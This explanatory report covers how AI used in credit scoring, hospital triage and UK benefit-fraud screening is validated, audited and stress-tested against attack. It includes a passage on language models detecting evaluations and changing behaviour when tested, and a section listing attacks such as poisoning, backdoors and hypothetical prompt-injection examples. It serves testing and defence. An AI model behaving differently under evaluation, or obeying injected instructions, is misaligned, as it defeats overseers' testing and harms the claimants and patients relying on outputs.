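# Audit, validation and adversarial stress testing of AI in finance, healthcare and public administration

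## What validation, audit and standards mean for AI systems

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first and which benefit payments to check more closely. Validation, audit and conformity assessment are ways of producing evidence that these systems work and that outsiders can check them. People often use the terms interchangeably, but an organisation can do one thoroughly and neglect the others. Technical standards provide agreed definitions and procedures for this work, and the law determines how much of it an organisation must do.

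### Three systems and the people they affect

A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay a loan. A loan officer, or software with a fixed cut-off, uses the estimate to approve or refuse the loan or set its interest rate. If the estimate is too high, someone who would have repaid loses the loan or pays more for it. The lender loses money when the estimate is too low, and the borrower takes on a debt they cannot repay.

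Hospitals use triage software to analyse scans and flag those with signs of something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these programs as medical devices. FDA (2020) describes the category as software that notifies designated clinicians when a time-sensitive image is waiting for review. An entry in FDA's *Product Classification* covers a variant that moves images with suspected lesions up the queue. The software makes no diagnosis, but its errors still delay care. A patient whose bleed it misses waits in the ordinary queue, and a false alarm takes a radiologist away from another patient.

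The third system belongs to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool from December 2025, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the evidence for high-scoring requests and approves or declines them. Honest claimants whom the model flags wait a median of one day longer for money they may need for food or rent, and get no advance if the employee wrongly declines the request. DWP told a parliamentary committee in a letter that staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million.

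In this last case, the model triggers a review by a member of staff. A minister's answer of October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), denied that the department uses AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff make the decisions there too.

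### How to count the errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a system decides which cases to flag. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A harmless case that it flags is a false positive.

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through triage software, and 200 of them show a bleed. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly leaves 8,820 of the 9,800 clean scans unflagged and wrongly flags the other 980. The radiologists receive 1,160 alerts, and fewer than one in six is real. This happens even when the software works properly, because bleeds are so rare that a small error rate among the clean scans produces more false alarms than there are real bleeds. The hospital can move the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but the software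 will then miss more bleeds. Statistics can't settle how many missed bleeds are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

A headline ratio can hide how many honest people a model flags. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the benefits tool, reported that the model was around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. If two in every hundred randomly chosen requests were fraudulent (an invented figure), then six in every hundred flagged requests would be, and the other 94 would come from honest claimants.

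Validation also depends on what counts as the correct answer. A flag on a scan can be compared with a later diagnosis. DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee declines the payment, so its statistics count a wrongful refusal as a success for the model. Lenders never find out whether an applicant they turned away would have repaid.

### Verification, validation, audit and certification

Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification. Validation checks, with evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use in its intended setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two by what the evaluator must know. In its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on testing AI, a software provider verifies a product by confirming that it matches the client's specification. The client validates it by checking that it meets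 their business needs, which requires an understanding of the user and the context. Testing, which can serve either purpose, is a repeatable procedure that measures some characteristic, such as the share of a fixed set of questions that a system answers correctly.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone sufficiently independent of the people who built or run it. How much independence is sufficient is disputed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary for the field, describes an auditor as gathering information about an object and evaluating how far it fulfils requirements defined beforehand. The object may be a product, a process or a management system.

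Conformity assessment is an umbrella term for testing, inspection, audit and many other activities. ISO/IEC define it as a demonstration "that specified requirements are fulfilled". Product law uses the term more narrowly for the procedure by which a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements before sale or use.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets its requirements. A third party neither provides the thing nor has an interest in using it. When providers make that statement about their own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as the provider, and a government purchasing body counts as a second party because it has a user's interest. Accreditation attests that the certifier is competent. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee, and they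 need not concern a product. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains that people most often associate certification with standards for management systems, which govern how a company organises its work.

Usage is less settled than these definitions suggest. ISO/IEC's vocabulary, for instance, ties verification to claims about what has already happened and validation to claims about an intended future use, which is similar but not identical to the engineers' distinction. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to define the terms for AI, in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

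An invented case shows why the differences matter. A lender orders a model that ranks its existing credit-card customers by their risk of missing three payments in the next year. The developer tests it on past records of such customers, and it reaches the specified accuracy. An auditor finds an owner, a sign-off, a data source and a test report for every version. The developer also holds a certificate for its quality-management system. The lender then uses the model to decide on loans to people who have never borrowed. The model relies most on years of card repayments, which these applicants don't have, so the software fills the gap with an average and produces scores that mean very little.

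The verification was sound, and so was the audit, given its criteria, but the lender lacked validation for the new use. US bank supervisors warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. An audit could have caught the problem only if its criteria had included evidence of fitness for each use.

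Checking a model's inputs cannot replace checking its results, and the benefits model is a real, though less clear-cut, example. Britain's watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, the IMA, asked whether the model used nationality as a risk factor. After a visit and a look at classified material, it was satisfied that the model did not (IMA, 2026). This finding concerns how the department built the model. DWP's own analysis of the model's results for the year to March 2025 found that it flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to refuse the requests it flagged. The model also flagged some age groups more often, and a smaller share of those flags were correct. The findings on nationality can both be true, because other facts on a claim form may correlate with it. They may also concern different versions, since DWP had promised to retrain the model.

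### The model and the system around it

A model is the component that turns inputs into a score, a label or a text. The system is everything that turns this output into a consequence: the data feeds, the screen, the staff and their instructions, the vendor and its contract. DWP does not show its employees the risk score or tell them that the model sent the case, and it mixes in control cases. These choices are part of the system. If the department displayed the score, the model would stay the same, but employees might start to defer to the score, and the pattern of refusals could change.

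The US rule on triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires performance testing of both the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy and its "triage effectiveness", for example whether clinicians get to the urgent images sooner. The second test matters because accurate software does not help if nobody sees its alerts. A draft on testing in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series likewise extends verification and validation to the interaction between AI components and the non-AI components around them.

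NIST expects the usual engineering approach of testing a system's parts separately, then testing how they work together, to work poorly for many AI systems, because it is hard to reason about how an unpredictable model will affect the software built on it. Knowledge is also split across the supply chain. The developer understands the model but rarely sees how a hospital or bank uses it, while the hospital or bank knows the setting but may not have access to the vendor's code, data and method.

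### Predictive models, generative models and agents

All three systems at the start of this section are predictive. They output a number or a label, which an evaluator can in principle compare with what turned out to be true. A generative model produces new content, such as a letter that explains a refusal or a draft report on a scan. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, are the most familiar kind. An agent takes actions towards a goal, and nowadays it usually has an LLM at its core. It might request documents from a claimant, change a record and release a payment.

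Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a right answer for each case, and generated text seldom has a single right answer. A draft radiology report may omit a small nodule even though every sentence in it is accurate, and two radiologists may disagree about whether the omission matters. The evaluator has to devise a scoring scheme and then show that it measures something worth measuring.

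An LLM's answers to the same question can also vary in quality, because it typically selects words partly by chance. If an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and sees no bad answer, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of bad answers is below about 1%, and only for questions like those tested. NIST considers it likely that some characteristics of LLM-based systems cannot be established with complete certainty.

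A generative model can also change after it has been validated. Many organisations use one over the internet that runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can update it at will. A hospital that finished its validation in March may be using a different model in June. NIST treats all evaluation results as time-bound, but a credit model that a bank runs on its own machines at least stays the same until the bank changes it.

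Agents are harder to validate because they act in a sequence of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, so there are soon too many possible paths to test them all.

Official methods still lag behind AI development. The US bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a 2026 draft on testing language models and agents, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's August draft covers statistical models, LLMs and agents in a single framework by leaving each organisation to assemble its own tests around its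 own objectives.

### Which documents bind whom

The demand for evidence can come from an act of parliament or from a non-binding document. These sources are usually ranked by legal force, as follows.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | The UK's Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as age |
| Binding rule | Those whom a statute places under the regulator | The US rule on triage software |
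| Supervisory guidance | Nobody directly; it describes what supervisors regard as sound practice | The 2026 US guidance on bank models |
| Procurement condition | The supplier who signs the contract | A hospital's demand for local test results before it pays |
| Voluntary technical standard | Nobody, until a law or a contract refers to it | ISO/IEC documents on testing AI |

The order in the middle of the table is not clear-cut. A contract term covers only one supplier, but the buyer can enforce it in court. Guidance covers a whole industry, but the US agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from theirs. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law, so banks have reason to consider the guidance.

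Committees write voluntary standards, such as the overview of testing in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series. NIST plans to give its draft on AI testing to the committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO/IEC group on AI. If the group takes up the draft, national delegations will negotiate the text, and NIST will have no more say than a typical contributor. NIST also publishes its own voluntary guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising, according to NIST's *Measure*.

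A law can give a voluntary standard legal effect in two ways. It can require companies to follow the standard, or it can state a general duty and presume that any company following the standard has met it, as the EU AI Act does. Under the second approach, a company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that its product meets the legal requirement.

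## Why good results in controlled tests may not hold in use

When a company has to show that its product meets a legal requirement, much of its evidence consists of test results. A developer runs the system on a set of cases, compares the outputs with the correct answers and reports a score. A bank, hospital or agency then reasons that the system scored well, so it will work here. The conclusion follows only if five other things are true:

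1. The test cases resemble the cases that the system will meet.
2. The labels, meaning the answers that the developer counts as correct, are right.
3. Users behave as the test assumed.
4. Conditions stay the same after the test.
5. The system behaves in use as it did in the test.

Developers often test under ideal conditions, with clean, complete inputs and cooperative users in a setting they choose. Nobody tries to fool the system or disputes its answers. Any of the five premises can then be false without lowering the test score.

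### How test cases differ from real ones

Controlled tests usually use cases that people have tidied beforehand. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a position paper on LLMs in medicine, discusses an evaluation in which a model outscored physicians on written cases. The evaluators acknowledged relying on the "careful work of clinicians to curate and 'clean up' cases". In an emergency department, working out which facts matter is a large part of a clinician's job.

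Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. The simplest kind is a change in prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an organisation runs 10,000 cases through it.

| | 10% of cases are positive | 1% of cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 1,000 | 100 |
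| Correct alarms (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless cases | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of these) | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 900 of 1,350, or 67% | 90 of 585, or 15% |

In general, with prevalence *p*, the share of alarms that are right is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Both columns describe the same tool. Measuring sensitivity requires plenty of positive cases, so testers have good reason to use a test set with a far higher proportion of them than occurs in practice. If a benefits agency bought a fraud detector because of the results in the first column but used it under the conditions in the second, about 17 in every 20 alarms would concern honest claimants.

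This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice they also change from place to place, because some patients or applicants are harder to classify than others.

### Labels, and the case of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

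Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alarms were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

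Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had relied on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be counted as correct for detecting what a doctor had already noticed, and antibiotic orders were among its inputs. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Hospitals buy the model to get a warning before their doctors act, and the Michigan definition is better for that purpose. The UK benefits model described earlier has a similar weakness, since its label is also a decision by staff.

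Other hospitals got different results, with published AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

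In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the first at every site. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

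Even the better model performed differently across the four sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the visits analysed involved sepsis and 13% of alarms were correct. Lower prevalence normally reduces the share of correct alarms, but at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, 20% were correct even though only 1.8% of visits involved sepsis. Most MetroHealth patients stayed only a few hours, and the model rarely raised false alarms about them, so its specificity was 96% there, against 83% in Michigan. A hospital therefore can't work out its own results by correcting another hospital's for prevalence.

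The choice of label also affects the measured performance of the second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from a Massachusetts hospital group with three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

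The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the definition the developers had used for training, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. In about two-thirds of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and they were probably easy to rank below the patients who did. Including them raises the AUC but doesn't help doctors with the harder cases.

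### What happens when people use the system

A system can perform well alone and still fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study run at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

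When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the course of action and significantly better at naming conditions.

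Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms; one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

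Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

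Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but thought it unclear whether people using those models would also do better. The participants also had to imagine their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

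An artificial test can also make a system look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that a health chatbot OpenAI launched in January 2026 recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test required a choice of four letters and forbade clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

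Researchers ran 60 of the original cases on six other models and varied the format. For the four clear emergencies, 17% of answers in the original format were scored as not urgent enough. The figure was 50% when both the question and the answer were in ordinary prose, and 21% when the models answered the same prose question with a letter. However, all the prose answers scored as not urgent enough advised getting care the same day, which the scoring placed in the category "within 24–48 hours".

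In a separate experiment on a case of severe asthma, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer freely and in none of 25 when it had to pick a letter. Neither study observed real patients, so the rate of dangerous advice in practice remains unknown. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues established that a headline error rate can depend heavily on the answer format, and that a more natural format doesn't always raise the score.

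### Conditions that change after the test

A model's results can get worse even though nobody has changed it. Suppose a lender builds a credit model on loans from years of low unemployment. In a recession, people with good payment records lose their jobs, and a clean record predicts repayment less well. Similarly, a benefits agency may change its claim form, or a hospital may start to admit sicker patients. Engineers often call these distribution shifts over time drift.

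Using a system can also change the data collected afterwards. A lender can't observe whether people it refused would have repaid, so its newer records describe only the kind of applicant it already accepts. Wong and colleagues worried about a similar loop in hospitals. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alarm might prompt those orders and so cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case, making the alarm look correct. The researchers found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version of the alarm system was introduced, and noted that all four sites had already been using alarms from the old version, so the switch was less likely to alter clinicians' habits. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

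Drift isn't inevitable over short periods. Dutta and colleagues tracked the sepsis model's accuracy weekly and detected no decline, but they followed it for less than six months.

### Tests that a system has seen or can recognise

A test should measure how a system handles new cases. Leakage occurs when a model can use information during the test that it would not or should not have. For example, a developer might put records from the same patient in both the training and test data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage had produced over-optimistic results in hundreds of machine-learning papers across many fields.

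The most familiar form in LLMs is contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. Developers train these models on so much text from the internet that they can't be sure what it contains. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so removing the original does not remove the copies. Restricting access to a benchmark gives only limited protection, because a developer may train a model on the output of another model that has already learned the questions.

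Contamination also affects base models, which have had only their first, general round of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, examined 20 benchmarks and base models and found that some of the models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that the researchers had not given them. A hospital that builds its own tool on a public base model may therefore inherit the contamination without knowing it. Evaluators can write new questions, as Bean and colleagues did with their ten scenarios, but these can also end up in training data once someone publishes them.

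Models can also pick up points from clues that exist only in a test, such as a list of possible answers. *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study by Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), tested six models on multiple-choice medical questions with images. The researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the images and 38% without them, when guessing would have given 20%. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its accuracy without images fell to 20%. The extra points had apparently come from familiar combinations of questions and options, which the model may have memorised from the internet.

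In another experiment, the researchers swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became the right one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, although the new images may have been harder to read. Other results were more reassuring. Shuffling the options did not lower GPT-5's accuracy when it had the image. The older GPT-4o scored only 3% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want from a system that has not received the scan.

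The fifth premise also fails if a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 LLMs to judge which of 746 records of AI sessions came from evaluations and which from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

When a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, its answers rarely show it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found that it differed between test questions and ordinary requests. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had detected a test. An evaluator who only searches the answers for such signs could easily miss the difference.

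A model's ability to recognise a test does not by itself invalidate the results. Li and colleagues measured whether models could identify a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. There is some evidence that they do act on it. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found that some models can alter their behaviour depending on whether they are being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. For now, this concern applies to LLMs and the agents built on them, and not to conventional credit scores, which come from fixed formulas that cannot represent whether they are being tested.

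### Why controlled tests are still useful, and what to add

Researchers could not have found most of these problems without controlled tests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could trace errors to the answer format because they kept the medical facts the same and changed one thing at a time, which is not possible with patients in a clinic. Controlled tests also let a buyer compare several products on the same cases and repeat the comparison after an update.

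Controlled tests also take less time and carry less risk than studies with participants. The Oxford team needed almost eight weeks to collect 2,400 responses and had to replace 98 participants because of a technical fault. The team used written scenarios partly to limit the risk to participants, and the advice to lie down in a dark room could have harmed someone who was really ill. Controlled tests are worth running even if they don't predict success in use. A model that can't identify a condition from a complete description will probably not identify it from a partial one, provided that the test format didn't cause the failure.

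Other kinds of trial relax the ideal conditions one by one. In an out-of-time test, the developer builds the model on older records and tests it on later ones. For example, a bank might build a model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. This takes little work because the records already exist, and it can detect drift, but it doesn't measure how staff will respond to the scores.

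In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while staff cannot see its output. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the hospital group trained the sepsis model on visits from early 2023 and ran it silently on 198,494 visits in 2024. At one plausible alarm threshold, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically about three and a half hours in advance, but only 11% of its alarms were correct. The hospitals learned this before any nurse had received an alarm. Hiding the scores also kept them from influencing doctors' orders, which were part of the definition of sepsis. Silent trials are easiest before an organisation depends on a system. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but their hospitals needed the alarms for patient care.

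Only a field trial, in which people use the system for real work, can test the third premise directly, and its value depends heavily on its design. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported on a single-hospital study funded by Google's parent company. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. Zero stops in 98 conversations gives 95% confidence only that the underlying rate is below about 3%, and only while a physician is watching. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot did better than a nurse or a paper form. The Oxford study did have a comparison group, which showed that people named the relevant conditions more often without the chatbots.

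## Testing against deliberate attack

In the trials described so far, the people using the system wanted it to work, but other people gain when a system fails. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition for several US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

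In adversarial testing, the tester deliberately chooses inputs or conditions to make the system fail, in order to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In red teaming, people or programs search for failures without a fixed list of test cases. Banks already do something similar in threat-led penetration tests, hiring specialists to attack their live computer systems.

### Describing the attacker

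No system withstands every attacker, so a test needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, an attack on availability makes it unusable, and an attack on privacy extracts confidential information. For generative models, they add misuse, where someone gets around the developer's restrictions to obtain harmful content.

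In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Attackers may have access to the training data, the source code or the model itself. Their budget, though not a separate category in the taxonomy, often determines whether an attack is practical. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker could easily submit that many to software that answers anyone automatically, but would struggle to do so if it locks an account after three failed attempts.

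A lender worried about false applications may face attackers with different knowledge and access. An applicant may know nothing about the credit model and be able to apply twice. A dishonest broker may submit hundreds of applications a month and learn which ones succeed. Someone who works for the vendor may be able to read the code. A test that simulates only the applicant gives the lender little evidence that it is safe from the broker.

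### The main kinds of attack

The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Attack | Lending | Medicine | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input to change the output | An applicant misstates details until the model approves the loan | A fraudster alters a scan to support an insurance claim | A claimant passes an identity check with someone else's face |
| Data poisoning: corrupting the data that a model learns from | A fraud ring repays many small loans so that the next model trusts similar applicants | An activist publishes false articles that end up in an LLM's training data | Fraudsters make harmless claims so that a retrained model treats their pattern as honest |
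| Privacy attack: extracting information about the data or the model | A competitor copies a credit model by sending it many queries | An outsider works out that a clinic's training data include a particular patient | An outsider works out which facts raise the fraud score |
| Prompt injection: putting instructions into text that an LLM reads | A bank statement contains hidden text asking for a favourable summary | A referral letter contains an instruction to leave out a warning | A supporting document contains an instruction to mark the claim as verified |

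Evasion attacks happen when the system is in use, and poisoning attacks happen before or during training. In a backdoor attack, a kind of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can treat data as instructions. The injection is direct if the user types the malicious instruction, and indirect if the LLM retrieves it in a document or web page. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for retrieval tools and agents already in use, indirect injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. A conventional credit scoring model that accepts only numbers is immune to prompt injection, but an attacker could still alter its inputs if the bank uses an LLM to extract those numbers from documents.

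### How an attack differs from bad luck

People use the word "robustness" for a system's ability to cope with four different things. Two of them are random noise and rare natural conditions. When a benefits agency compares claimants' selfies with their passport photos, a cheap camera may add noise, or a claimant may have a bandage over one eye. Nobody intends either of these to cause an error, and the agency can estimate their effects by collecting enough photos of each kind.

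A worst-case perturbation is the change to an input that does the most damage within a set limit. For an input *x* with the correct answer *y*, the tester looks for the change *δ* that achieves

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *f* is the model, *L* measures how wrong its output is and *ε* is the largest change allowed. The usual method takes a small step in the direction that increases the error most, pulls the result back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats.

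Such a change can do far more harm than noise of the same size. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, and each may rise or fall by one unit. Random rises and falls mostly cancel out, so they typically shift the total by about 100. If every change goes in the same direction, the total shifts by 10,000.

An adaptive human attacker watches how the system responds and changes tactics. They can ignore the limit *ε*, for example by wearing a mask, which changes a large part of the picture. They may not need the mathematics either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised by simple means such as cropping or blurring images. The agency therefore can't infer from a good result against worst-case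 perturbations how its identity check will handle a person in a mask.

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 cases right, and an attack overturns 184 of those. The attack success rate is 184 ÷ 920, or 20%. The model still gets 736 cases right, so its accuracy under attack is 73.6%. An evaluator who divided by all 1,000 cases would report a success rate of 18.4%, and one who also counted the 80 cases that were wrong before the attack would report 26.4%.

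The figures are even harder to compare for LLMs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates often fail to support claims that one system is safer than another. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a comparison that would be meaningless however many patients took part.

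Reported attack success rates differ partly because they count different numbers of attempts. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 50 attempts is 64%. A vendor could truthfully report 2% for this attack, and a rival's security team could truthfully report 64%.

Reported success rates also depend on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. An automated judge that recognises all 10 but wrongly counts 3% of the failed attacks as successes will report about 40 successes, or 4% instead of 1%. A difference of a few percentage points between two products may therefore come entirely from their judges.

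### Why random trials don't limit an attacker

The rule that 300 trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 1% follows from the probability of 300 successes in a row, which is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ if the true failure rate is *p*. At *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so a system that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time.

Trials give a reliable estimate of a system's failure rate only if the evaluator draws them at random from the cases the system will meet, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a system fail. Three hundred random trials have only a 3% chance of including such an input. An attacker who finds one by searching can submit it repeatedly, and the system may fail every time, even though the estimate for ordinary users is still correct.

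### An attack on credit models in calm and volatile markets

Banks test how their losses would grow in a recession, and security researchers test models against attack, but they usually do so separately. Baviskar (2025) combined the two in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* and concluded that the impact of an attack nearly doubled under macroeconomic stress.

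The data were loans made in 2014 and 2015 through Lending Club, a US online lender. Baviskar sorted them by the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US share prices, and trained one model on loans from calm periods and another on loans from volatile ones. Baviskar then ran the same worst-case attack on both models, using 2,000 test loans for each.

| Before → after the attack | Calm | Volatile |
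|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.0000 → 0.9554 | 1.0000 → 0.9123 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% → 59.4% | 99.7% → 61.6% |
| Expected loss per loan | $157 → $491 | $162 → $482 |
| Share of defaults missed when flagging the riskier half of loans | 0.9% → 2.3% | 1.6% → 5.8% |

The headline result comes from the first row, where the AUC fell by 0.0877 in volatile periods and by 0.0446 in calm ones, a ratio of 1.97. The share of missed defaults also rose more in volatile periods. But accuracy and expected loss, which are closer to what a bank cares about, both worsened slightly more in calm periods.

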